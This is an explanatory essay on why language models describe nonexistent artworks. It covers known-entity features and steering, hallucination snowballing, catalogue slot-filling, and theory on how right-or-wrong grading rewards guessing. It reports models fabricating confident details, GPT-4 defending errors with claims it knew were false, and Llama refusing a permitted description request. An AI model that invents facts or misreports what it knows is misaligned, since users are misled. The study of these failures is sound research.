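If a model's reply depends on how familiar a name is, the model must process *The Glass Merchant* differently from *The Milkmaid*, which appears often in the pretraining text. Since 2024, researchers have found that activity inside several language models differs between familiar and unfamiliar names. This *known-entity signal* marks a name as familiar and makes the model more likely to answer. (An *entity* is anything with a name, such as a person, a film or a painting.) Researchers disagree about how much the signal affects whether a model answers or abstains.

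### Features and steering

A language model converts each token into a long list of numbers, its *activations*, and revises the list in a series of steps, or *layers*. These revisions add information from earlier tokens, so the list at "Merchant" can reflect the whole title and the name "Vermeer" before it. A single number is hard to interpret because it helps represent many different things.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate program that researchers train to rewrite these numbers as a sum of simpler parts:

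x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + aₘdₘ + b

Here x is the list of activations at one token in one layer, and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern of numbers, known as a *feature*, and each a measures how active that feature is. Training minimizes the sum of two terms:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)

The first term is the error in the reconstructed list x̂, and λ sets the penalty for each active feature. The penalty keeps all but a small share of the features inactive at any one token. Researchers can examine the texts that activate a feature and label it, though the label is their interpretation.

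A feature that is active on familiar names does not necessarily affect the reply. Researchers test whether it can by *steering*, which means adding a multiple of the feature to the activations while the model is running:

x_new = x + αd

A positive α raises the feature and a negative α lowers it. If raising a feature for unfamiliar names makes the model decline to answer an easy question, the feature can at least influence whether the model abstains.

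### Known and unknown films and songs

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such features in two of Google's Gemma 2 models and repeated the work on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They collected nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from the database Wikidata, and had the models complete facts about them, such as who directed a film or performed a song. They labelled an entity "known" if the model got at least two facts right and "unknown" if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. The labels therefore depend on what the model could recall, not on whether the entity exists, so an obscure real song could be labelled "unknown".

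They then compared how often each feature was active at the last token of known and unknown names. The features that best separated the two groups across all four entity types were in the middle layers. In the smaller Gemma model, one feature was active on the film title *12 Angry Men*, and another on the invented *20 Angry Men*. The second feature was also active on "The Beatles song 'Turquoise Submarine'", which combines a real band with an invented title.

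To check whether the features were simply responding to improbable words, Ferrando and colleagues ran the models on ordinary web text. They found almost no correlation between the features' activation and how predictable each token was. They also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The feature for unknown names was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model, 55% in the larger one and 76% in Llama, while the feature for known names was active on 6%, 22% and 13%. As expected, the feature for unknown names was active more often, but in both Gemma models it was inactive for nearly half of the new songs.

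For the steering tests, the researchers asked the chat version of the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown entities. Raising the unknown-name feature made the model abstain almost every time, and removing that feature's direction from its weights made it abstain much less often. Raising the known-name feature reduced abstention only slightly in Gemma and not at all in Llama. Still, in one example, Gemma originally declined to answer a question about a nonexistent basketball player called Wilson Brown, but invented facts about him after the researchers raised the known-name feature.

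Steering is crude, however. Without it, the model gave Berlin as the birthplace of Leo Barnhorst, a player whose name was unfamiliar to it. At a steering strength of 400, it replied that it could not find any information about him. At 500, it described him as a professional soccer player, and at still higher strengths some of its replies broke down into fragments.

Ferrando and colleagues also found that one way the features could work is by changing *attention*, the process language models use to move information between tokens. Some attention components carry facts about an entity from its name to the end of the question, where the answer begins. These components attended more to known names. Raising the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, which would make the facts harder to retrieve.

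### Abstention as the default

In 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a method for tracing how features raise or lower one another as a model produces a particular word. A companion study applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The researchers asked Claude which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no definitive record of a sports figure by that name. They traced this reply to a group of "can't answer" features, which seem to be active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features for unfamiliar names strengthened them. When Claude was asked the same question about Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppressed both the "can't answer" features and the features for unfamiliar names, and Claude answered "Basketball".

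Steering mostly supported this account. When the researchers raised the familiar-name features in the question about Batkin, Claude named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. When they lowered those features in the question about Jordan, Claude sometimes replied with words suggesting uncertainty.

Researchers in the same study also asked Claude to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. When they asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher at Anthropic, Claude declined to answer. Several of the familiar-name features were active for Karpathy, though less so than for Jordan, and reducing their activity enough made Claude decline that question too. The researchers suggest that Karpathy's name suppressed Claude's default of declining, even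 though the model could not reliably recall a paper of his.

The choice of such a famous paper is consistent with *Popular but Wrong* (2025), which found that wrong answers tend to name entities more popular than the correct ones. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) studied the reverse question of who wrote a given paper, and found that the fabrication rate correlated with the paper's citation count.

### A real painter and an invented title

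None of these studies asked a model to describe an invented painting by a real painter, so what follows is an inference from them. Suppose a user asks, "What does the lighting in Vermeer's *The Glass Merchant* convey?"

1. The "can't answer" features become active because a user has asked the assistant a question.
2. "Vermeer" activates the familiar-name features, which suppress the "can't answer" features.
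3. The title may activate the unfamiliar-name features. It may also fail to, because it consists of ordinary words, resembles *The Glass of Wine* and comes straight after a familiar name.
4. By the end of the question, these influences have combined. If the painter's name outweighs the default and any warning from the title, the reply begins as a description, and each later token continues from there.

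Some invented numbers can illustrate the competition. Suppose the model answers if the total is positive and abstains if it is negative. If the default contributes −3, the name "Vermeer" +5 and the unfamiliar title −1, the total is +1, so the model describes the painting.

If the user instead attributes *The Glass Merchant* to a made-up painter, say Cornelis Vroudemaar, the unfamiliar name might contribute −1. That brings the total to −5, and the model abstains, even though the question assumes just as firmly that the painting exists. An invented title by a real artist is therefore the harder case, because the artist's familiar name suppresses abstention about the painting.

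The outcome depends on the relative strengths of the painter's name and the title. If the title contributed −3, the total for Vermeer would be −1, and the model would abstain despite recognizing the painter. Nobody in these studies measured those strengths for paintings. Researchers could test the inference by pairing the same invented titles with famous and made-up painters and comparing how often a model abstains.

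Only some of the existing evidence supports the inference. "Turquoise Submarine" activated the unknown-name feature even though the Beatles are famous, so an unfamiliar title can still activate the feature when the artist is real. But this is a single example chosen to illustrate the feature, and the paper does not give the model's reply to a question about the song. The Karpathy error shows that a familiar name can be enough to produce a wrong answer, but that question, like a request to name any painting by Vermeer, contained no unfamiliar title.

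Glenn Gould's supposed recording of Chopin's Ballades may be even harder for a model to recognize as nonexistent. Gould, Chopin and the Ballades are all real and famous, and only the combination is false, so a signal that responds to each name separately would give no warning. To abstain, the model would have to detect that it could recall no connection between Gould and the Ballades.

### Whether models use the signal

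The Gemma and Llama models Ferrando studied and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku all date from 2024. The Gemma and Llama models are also small. Outside researchers cannot examine the models behind ChatGPT in this way. Later work has extended the finding to newer models, but most of these are also small.

Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, studied twelve models from four families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The test set contained the names of 1,200 real Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians, along with 240 invented names. In every family, a probe could separate the real names from the invented ones before the model began its answer.

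Only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, regularly declined to answer. In tests on an earlier, smaller set of names, steering it towards unfamiliarity raised abstention on well-known names from 24% to 100%, and steering it the other way reduced abstention on unknown names from 73% to zero. The largest Qwen3 model also carried a familiarity signal, yet it confidently made up answers to questions about obscure people and places. Apparently, a model can detect that a name is unfamiliar without having learned to abstain when it is.

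*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) is the main challenge to the steering evidence. Che and Li confirmed that the two Gemma features published by Ferrando's team distinguish known from unknown names. Steering with the original method raised abstention on 400 unknown entities from 33% to 79%. But this method adds a pattern about twice as large as the activations and pushes the feature far above any value that ordinary questions produce.

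Che and Li therefore set the unknown-name feature to a value that was high but within its normal range. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is small enough to be due to chance. They also copied values between matched questions about known and unknown entities. Giving a known entity the feature value of an unknown one reproduced about 12% of the natural difference in abstention, which was not clearly distinguishable from zero. Steering had shown that the feature could control the reply, but not that the model normally relies on it. Anthropic's researchers reported a similar difficulty with Claude. They often needed very strong interventions, and raising the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make it decline the question about Michael Jordan.

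Another of their experiments suggests that the relevant information may be elsewhere in the activations. It used 500 pairs of a common name and a rare alias, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and "BFP4F". The model was 11.2 percentage points more accurate when the question used the common name. Copying all the activations at the end of the common name into the question with the alias recovered nearly all of that gain, but copying only the known-name feature recovered none of it. The result counts against a single familiarity switch, but it is compatible with a signal spread across many features.

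A model may also detect that a name is invented and still describe the thing named. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a pattern inside models of 1 to 9 billion parameters separated fake entities from real ones perfectly, but steering the models along that pattern barely changed their behaviour. The paper attributes this to a mechanism that copies the most prominent name in the question into the output and outweighs the signal that the name is fake. If the same happens with artworks, a reply could repeat the title *The Glass Merchant* and then describe the work.

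Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured this competition just before the first word of the reply. They took the model's highest score for any token that could begin an answer and subtracted its highest score for any token that could begin an abstention:

Δ = (best answer score) − (best abstention score)

A Δ of zero or more means that the model leans towards answering. Across ten models, the sign of Δ matched whether the model then answered 97.6% of the time. Δ tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, so the models partly distinguished them from answerable ones. But on average, 27% of unanswerable questions still had a Δ of zero or more.

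The researchers traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small set of components, about 5% of the total in a typical model. Components that promoted answering acted mostly in earlier layers, while those that promoted abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse a decision to answer. Even amplifying the abstention components by a factor of 1,000 had little effect on wrong answers.

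This sequence is almost the reverse of the one in Claude, which declines to answer by default unless a familiar name overrides that default. Both accounts could be correct, because the models and the questions were different. Nguyen and colleagues used questions that had no definite answer or lacked the necessary text, not questions about invented names. In either account, the model would answer if the painter was famous and the title triggered only a weak warning.

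A model that detects an unfamiliar name could also produce a vague but true statement. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) tested this option and found that models strongly preferred specific completions, whether or not the entity was familiar.

### Familiarity and knowledge of a work

A familiar name is at best indirect evidence that a model will answer correctly. In an earlier study of Polish models, Brzezinka found that the models' internal activity distinguished well-known names from invented ones almost perfectly but was a much weaker predictor of whether the answer would be correct. A model may associate Vermeer with Delft, windows and ultramarine without having learned which pictures he painted.

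More exposure helps on average. In the later study, the largest model in the Polish Bielik family correctly answered 6% of questions about the people and places with the least-viewed Wikipedia pages, and 68% of those about the people and places with the most-viewed pages. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models had to choose between two scientists and made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. In one GPT setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. The models may have learned enough about the famous scientist to rule that person out.

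A capable model might have learned Vermeer's few paintings well enough for an invented title to stand out. Fabrication could be more common with artists whose fame keeps the model from declining to answer but whose complete works it has not learned. Gould, with his large discography, may fit that description better than Vermeer.

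## Where the invented details come from

Once the model has begun to describe *The Glass Merchant*, it has to produce a date, a subject, some pigments and a history of ownership. Neither the painting nor any writing about it exists, so the model must draw these details from what it has learned about Vermeer, other paintings and how people write about art, and from the sentences it has already produced.

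### One detail at a time

The probability of an answer is a product with one factor for each token. Grouping the tokens into larger details does not change the product, so for part of the essay on *The Glass Merchant* it could be written like this:

P(date, subject, pigment, owner | question) = P(date | question) × P(subject | question, date) × P(pigment | question, date, subject) × P(owner | question, date, subject, pigment)

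None of these factors depends on a painting.

The constructed paragraph on *The Glass Merchant* shows how this can work. Vermeer's name makes a date between the 1650s and his death in 1675 likely, and oil on canvas far more likely than watercolour. If the model picks "c. 1662–64", a domestic interior becomes more likely, because Vermeer's surviving biblical and mythological scenes are early works. His interiors often have a window at the left, and the title suggests a merchant and some glass, so the merchant can hold a goblet up to the light. If he is judging it, a young woman can wait for his verdict.

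Some steps depend heavily on the one before. For example, the model might give "ultramarine" a probability of 60% just after mentioning a blue sleeve and 2% just after a red one. The closing remark about vanity depends on the fragile glassware, which the model included only because of the title.

*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) attributes such effects to learned associations between sequences of words. A mention of "Lion King" makes "Elton John" more likely, even when Elton John is the wrong answer. "Vermeer" could make "ultramarine" more likely in the same way, whether or not the painting exists.

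The finished essay is coherent because each detail has to fit the text before it. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) illustrates this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks ChatGPT to think of an object and tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When the user gives up, ChatGPT names an object that fits all its earlier answers. If the user regenerates that reply, ChatGPT sometimes names a different object that fits equally well, so it had not settled on an object at the start. Each sentence about *The Glass Merchant* similarly narrows down what the painting could look like, though there was never a particular painting to describe.

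Shanahan and colleagues note that a program could avoid this problem in the game by recording an object in hidden notes. Many current models write out some reasoning before they answer, so they could decide on a painting's date and subject in advance. This might make the essay more consistent, but unless the model looked something up, it would generate the notes by the same process of prediction as the essay.

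### Five plausible details

A model may not have learned the particulars of every real Vermeer, in which case it has to guess about real paintings too. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives five typical details about one of them: its date, setting, main pigment, first sale and subject. Suppose also that each detail is 70% likely to be right and that they are independent, so that getting one right has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are right is then

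0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17

or about 17%. Most such descriptions would contain an error, but they would also be largely true. On average, 3.5 of the five details would be right, and at least three would be right about 84% of the time.

If the model gives the same five details about *The Glass Merchant*, each is just as typical of Vermeer and sounds just as likely. But none of them can be true, because the painting does not exist. The 70% described how often such details fit Vermeer's real paintings.

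Treating the details as independent is a simplification. A date of about 1655 and a biblical subject, for example, will tend to be right or wrong together. If each of the five details is right 70% of the time, the chance of getting them all right could be anywhere from zero, if every description contains at least one error, to 70%, if the details are always right or wrong together.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) applied the same kind of calculation to long tasks in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. If a model completes each step correctly with probability *p*, it completes *t* steps without an error with probability *pᵗ*, provided that *p* stays constant and the model never corrects itself. They tested whether *p* stays constant by having models look up numbers in a list and keep a running total, after putting wrong totals into the record of earlier turns. They scored each turn only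 on whether the model added the new number correctly, so starting from a wrong total did not count against the model.

The more errors the record contained, the less accurate the later turns became, and using a larger model did not solve the problem. Models that wrote out their reasoning first did not have this problem. Keeping a running total is very different from writing about art, but the result raises the question of whether one invented detail makes the next more likely.

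### Defending an early error

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied what they call *snowballing*, in which a model gives a wrong answer and then supports it with further false claims. They gave GPT-4 and the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The questions asked whether a number was prime, whether a list of flights connected two cities, or whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain university.

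ChatGPT and GPT-4 both began their answers with "Yes" or "No" more than 95% of the time and explained afterwards. ChatGPT was right on about 40% of the questions and GPT-4 on about 17%. These scores may understate the models' ability, because every question in a set had the same correct answer, so a model that leaned towards the other answer would do badly on the whole set.

When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether a senator from New Hampshire had attended the University of Pennsylvania, it answered yes and named John P. Hale. When they asked separately whether Hale had studied there, it answered no and correctly named Bowdoin College. Across the three question sets, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its own false supporting claims when they were presented separately, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Missing information therefore cannot fully explain these claims. The researchers suggest that the models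 produced them because they fit the answer already given.

Answering "Yes" to the question about senators committed GPT-4 to a senator who did not exist, and it then misstated a real senator's education. A reply that begins "*The Glass Merchant* is an oil painting by Vermeer" similarly commits ChatGPT to an invented painting in its first few words.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering eliminated the errors about senators and considerably reduced the others. But in about 95% of its remaining wrong answers, GPT-4 supported the answer with a claim it could identify as false.

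Zhang and colleagues only hypothesized that snowballing also happens in open-ended writing, and later studies differ on how strong the effect is. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 183 people. They planted an error in the first sentence, such as changing Harrison Ford's birth date from 13 July 1942 to 14 July 1943, and let the model continue. The share of correct facts in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all the text after the first sentence, the share was slightly higher with the planted error than without it.

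Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked instead at errors that small, freely downloadable models made on their own. A claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the previous claim was unsupported. This ratio was higher for larger models, although they made fewer errors overall. Errors could also cluster because some topics are harder than others, but the effect remained when Chakrabarti analysed only answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims. The study is a single-author preprint. Another language model, Claude, checked the claims, and no human checked its verdicts.

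Even the highest of these ratios would make little difference to the five-detail example. If each detail still had a 30% chance of being wrong overall, the chance that all five were right would rise from 17% to about 22%, because clustered errors leave more descriptions with no errors.

The two studies need not conflict. A wrong birthday hardly affects what else can be written about Harrison Ford, and GPT-4o had many true facts about him to draw on. For *The Glass Merchant*, the false claim is that the painting exists. Every later sentence about it depends on that claim, and the model has no true facts to return to. Neither study tested this kind of error, so the weak effect in the biographies does not show that the effect would be weak here.

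*PHRBench* (2026) tested whether models recover from a false statement in their input. It gave 18 models questions about science and programming, with background information that was either true or contained one false element. The false versions reduced accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2 lost the most, 16.9 points, but it was also the most accurate model when the background was true. Models rarely corrected the false statement and then reached the right answer.

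A longer conversation gives the model more to build on. *MM-Snowball* (2026) uses test dialogues about images. In these dialogues, one question assumes the image contains an object that isn't there, the next refers to the object as "it" or "they", and a third asks the model to explain or compare something about it. Someone who had read about the green goblet in *The Glass Merchant* might likewise ask why Vermeer chose green. A direct answer would give a symbolic meaning to a colour the model had made up.

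### The slots in a catalogue entry

The form of the answer largely determines which kinds of detail the model has to supply. A catalogue entry normally gives the artist, title, date, materials, dimensions, present location and former owners, often in a fixed order, and a longer one adds interpretation. Each of these fills a *slot*, a place where readers expect a particular kind of information. After "oil on canvas" in such an entry, the next words are much more likely to be a pair of measurements than a remark about the painter's childhood.

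Liner notes also have slots for the label, place and year, and they often comment on the tempo and what critics thought. The constructed Gould paragraph includes all of these.

The form also makes some replies unlikely. An entry on a painting by a famous artist rarely lists the materials as unknown, so a model continuing such an entry will probably name some. It would have to stop the entry and write a different kind of reply to express doubt that the painting exists.

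In *Speaking images*, Bernasconi and Marfia (2025) made videos in which figures in artworks explain the works. They gave 15 images to Meta's Llama 3.2 and asked it to describe each artwork in two sentences, as if a man or woman in it were speaking. They report that its descriptions of artworks usually resembled student assignments in art history, covering the scene, the subject and the notable features of the work.

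The prompt did not ask for the artist, but Llama tended to name one, especially for paintings. It named the right artist for three of the 15 images and a different real painter for three others. It attributed *Azzurri*, which Ettore Tito painted in 1909, to John Singer Sargent, an American painter of the same period. This kind of description has a place for the artist's name, and Llama supplied one that suited the picture.

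Three out of 15 is not a fair measure of how well Llama recognizes painters, because the images included three contemporary photographs and the back of a picture frame. The prompt also encouraged invention by asking Llama to speak as one of the characters. When Llama did not seem to recognize Wayne Thiebaud's painting of a smartly dressed couple eating hot dogs, it made up a scene at a ballpark, which is a reasonable response to that request.

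When Bernasconi and Marfia added the real artist, title and date to the prompt, Llama sometimes produced a refusal instead of a description, on the grounds that it had no access to a database with the information. Its output also cast doubt on whether one real photograph, Mario Dondero's portrait of the artist Alberto Burri, could exist. A request for an art description is therefore likely, but not certain, to produce an essay.

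A model can also take details from its earlier answers. In *Using AI in documentation*, Giannachi and Dekker (2025) asked ChatGPT-3.5 how it would document several works by the American artist Lynn Hershman Leeson. For *Roberta Breitmore*, a 1970s performance in which Hershman Leeson lived as an invented woman, its suggestions included an interactive archive and community engagement. It suggested community engagement again for *Agent Ruby*, a web-based character that talks to visitors.

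Giannachi and Dekker then asked ChatGPT-3.5 about *Cyborgian Rhapsody*, a series of four short films that Hershman Leeson made between 1994 and 2023. ChatGPT treated the series as a single work that museums had exhibited, and it based its suggestions on what it had already written about her other works. Giannachi and Dekker attribute the errors to a lack of information. The model was last updated in January 2022, and two of the films date from 2022 and 2023.

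This is weaker evidence about descriptions than it appears, because the question asked for a plan. If all the questions were part of one conversation, the model was also continuing a text that included its earlier answers, which would make repetition more likely. But the mistake about the series is what one would expect from a model filling in a standard form. Such a form usually has room for one title, one work and one exhibition history, so four films made over nearly thirty years do not fit it well.

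Longer answers need more details. Zhao and colleagues found that the share of correct facts in biographies written by GPT-4o fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. They tested several explanations and concluded that the model was mainly running out of facts it had learned reliably. The share was 86.0% when they asked for 400 words on a person's early life and, separately, 400 on the person's career, but 88.3% when each 400-word answer was split between the two topics.

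The model has no facts about *The Glass Merchant*, but it does have facts about Vermeer and seventeenth-century Delft, and a short essay may need little else. A longer essay would need more details about the painting itself, such as its size, its condition and the names of its owners, all of which the model would have to invent.

### Whether everything is recombination

Some invented details are well described as rearranged training text, but others are not. Giannachi and Dekker call what ChatGPT-3.5 produces "a recombined past", and many people similarly assume that a language model can only rearrange what was in its training text.

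Some details in the paragraph on *The Glass Merchant*, such as the ultramarine and the Amsterdam sale, are true of Vermeer's real paintings. The dealer's fur-trimmed jacket also comes from Vermeer's work, but in his paintings women wear it. A reader can trace details like these to their sources and see what has changed.

The date "c. 1662–64" is a typical guess and need not come from any single painting. It falls around the middle of Vermeer's career, and a model could produce it because his name often appears near dates from those years. Llama's attribution of *Azzurri* to Sargent was probably a similar guess, since it suited the period and didn't require any text linking him to that picture. These guesses are recombination only in a loose sense that includes patterns drawn from many examples.

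An inventory number is harder to explain in this way. Suppose the paragraph had also included "inv. no. 4172". The form of a catalogue entry makes a number likely at that point, but little in the text favours one number over another. If a model gave a four-digit number a probability of 95% and spread that probability evenly over all 10,000 possibilities, each number would have a probability of 0.0095%. The random draw would then determine the number almost entirely. Real models favour some digits over others, but that preference would have nothing to do with the painting.

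ChatGPT attributed a quotation to page 97 of Little's 68-page book, perhaps because the citation format required a page number. A model can also invent a detail to fit a claim it has already made. When GPT-4 wrongly told Zhang and colleagues that 9,677 was not prime, it gave 13 × 745 as the factorization. That product is 9,685, so GPT-4 is unlikely to have copied the equation from anywhere.

The digits in these examples occur in the training text, but so do the letters of every word the model writes. Counting reused digits as recombination would make an accurate museum catalogue recombination too, and the term would no longer explain why a detail is false. Some invented details are not recombination if the term means reassembling facts or phrases that someone has already written.

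It can be hard to tell whether a detail is borrowed, typical or arbitrary. Borrowed and typical details should recur more often than arbitrary ones when the model answers the same question again, but a model that always picks the most likely token would repeat an arbitrary number too. "Inv. no. 4172" could also be another painting's real inventory number, which the model reproduced and attached to *The Glass Merchant*.

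## Why training favours an answer over "I do not know this work"

ChatGPT could reply that it does not know *The Glass Merchant* instead of inventing an owner or an inventory number for it. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why models so often answer anyway. It argues that pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, and that the tests developers rely on afterwards reward guessing. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. A revised version with new experiments, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

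In one example, they asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", and DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different title. The real title is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning*. All three chatbots attached an invented title to a real author, much as a chatbot does when it describes a Vermeer that does not exist.

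### Writing statements and judging them

The argument begins by comparing two tasks, writing a valid statement and judging whether a given statement is valid. For the second task, imagine a pile of statements. Half come from the training text, which the theory assumes to be free of errors, and half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can sort this pile by marking a statement as valid if it gives the statement a probability above a cut-off of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

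error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how badly *calibrated* the model is, meaning how far its probabilities depart from actual frequencies. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their total probability in the source of the training text.

The 2 comes from how the pile is made up. Each error accounts for 1/(2|E|) of the pile. An error that passes the cut-off has a probability of more than 1/|E| in the model's writing, so it is at least twice as common there as in the pile. Valid statements below the cut-off also matter, because a calibrated model gives all the statements below the cut-off about the right total probability. If it gives the valid ones too little, the rest must go to errors.

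A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". The version of the theorem for questions therefore subtracts 2/364, or about 0.5%. If a model misjudged 20% of the pile and δ were 2%, at least 37% of its answers would be wrong.

Pretraining tends to make the calibration error δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. A model that always wrote "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated and useless for predicting text. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and decline the rest. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the claim that every language model must fabricate. Their result applies to pretrained models, before post-training has taught them when to abstain.

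### Facts that appear only once

Some errors, such as misspellings of common words, are easy to recognize because the training text follows a pattern, so pretrained models rarely make them. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work out one that was missing from its training text.

Kalai and Vempala proved a result about such facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). The later paper extends that result to questions and abstentions, and uses the *singleton rate*, which is the number of questions that the training text answers exactly once, divided by the number of training examples.

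Suppose a training text contains ten statements about who first owned a painting. Four concern painting A, three concern painting B, and C, D and E have one each. Three of the ten statements concern a painting mentioned only once, so the singleton rate is 30%. This rate also estimates the chance that an eleventh statement from the same source would concern a painting the text has not mentioned. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing and rests on the idea that a source still producing many one-off items probably has many others that have not appeared yet.

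If owners follow no pattern, a model cannot infer from its training text who owns a painting the text never mentions. A calibrated model that gives answers about as often as its training text does will nearly always get the owner of such a painting wrong. It should therefore be wrong about 30% of the time overall, even though every statement in its training text was true. By the same reasoning, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should give false answers on at least 20% of birthday facts.

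Those round figures leave out some corrections. The full theorem, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. With ten examples, the third term is about 15, so the formula guarantees nothing, and the example above only illustrates the idea. With 100 million examples about birthdays and a singleton rate of 20%, the guaranteed floor is about 18% before subtracting δ. Country capitals appear so often that their singleton rate is practically zero. The theorem then sets no useful floor, and models do in fact rarely get capitals wrong.

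### How right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could in principle teach a model to abstain when it would otherwise guess. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models works against this. Most benchmarks, the tests developers use to compare models, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. An abstention therefore scores zero, while any guess that might be right scores more on average (0.05 points if it has a 5% chance of being right).

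The remedy they discuss is to deduct points for wrong answers. The deduction depends on a threshold *t*, the confidence a model should have before it answers, and equals t/(1 − t). For a guess that has a probability *p* of being right, the average score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and the 5% guess earns 0.05 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.8 on average. Abstaining, which still scores zero, is now much better. (The 2025 version misprints this deduction as 2.)

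| Threshold *t* | Cost of a wrong answer | Average score, 5% guess | Average score, 80% guess | Score for abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.50 | −1.00 | 0 |

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, another language model scores replies out of ten. The scoring instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that may contain fabrications and 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user, so an abstention might well score 3 or 4.

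The choice of scoring can change which model looks better. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two small models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini scores two percentage points higher. If each correct answer earned one point and each wrong answer lost one, o4-mini would score −51 per hundred questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4.

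A separate run in the *Nature* paper suggests that the newer model scored lower because it abstained, not because it knew less. With no instruction about scoring, the newer model got 16.0% of the questions right, against 20.6% for o4-mini. When both models were told to make their best guess, the newer model almost stopped abstaining and got 21.8% right, against 20.2% for o4-mini.

In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice. Each model then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, the program replaced them with an abstention. This removed many wrong answers but also some correct ones. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 when one point was deducted for each error. The other three models showed the same pattern, so a developer who looked only at accuracy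 would have had a reason to leave the safeguard out.

Kalai and colleagues recommend that tests state the scoring rule in the question, which they call an *open rubric*. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and abstain when errors are heavily penalised.

### Whether the argument covers works that do not exist

Most of this theory concerns real things. The singleton theorem assumes that each question has one correct answer besides an abstention, and it weights each question by how often it occurs in the source of the training text. *The Glass Merchant* does not exist and has never had an owner, so error-free text would not name one even once. The singleton rate therefore gives no minimum for how often a model will describe the painting.

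Kalai and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap for books and articles. A publication's title seldom appears only once, because people mention it on web pages, in CVs and in other publications, yet invented references have been a prominent kind of fabrication. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause could be how models store information, because a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles. Vermeer's few paintings are a similar case, since their titles also appear in many texts.

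The comparison between writing and judging is more useful here because "Vermeer painted *The Glass Merchant*" is the kind of plausible error a model has to recognize. OpenAI points out that pretraining text has no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model trains only on examples of fluent language. Catalogues list what Vermeer painted, and hardly anyone writes out titles he never used. A model can learn from the catalogues what a Vermeer title is like without learning that the list is complete. But the theorem covers the kinds of question found in the training text, and it doesn't predict how many errors a model will make about a newly invented title.

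The argument about grading applies only indirectly. If a test asks only about real paintings, neither "I don't know this work" nor "Vermeer painted no such picture" earns a point. Training a model to do well on such a test encourages it to describe a painting for any title it receives. A denial can count as correct only if the test includes some invented titles.

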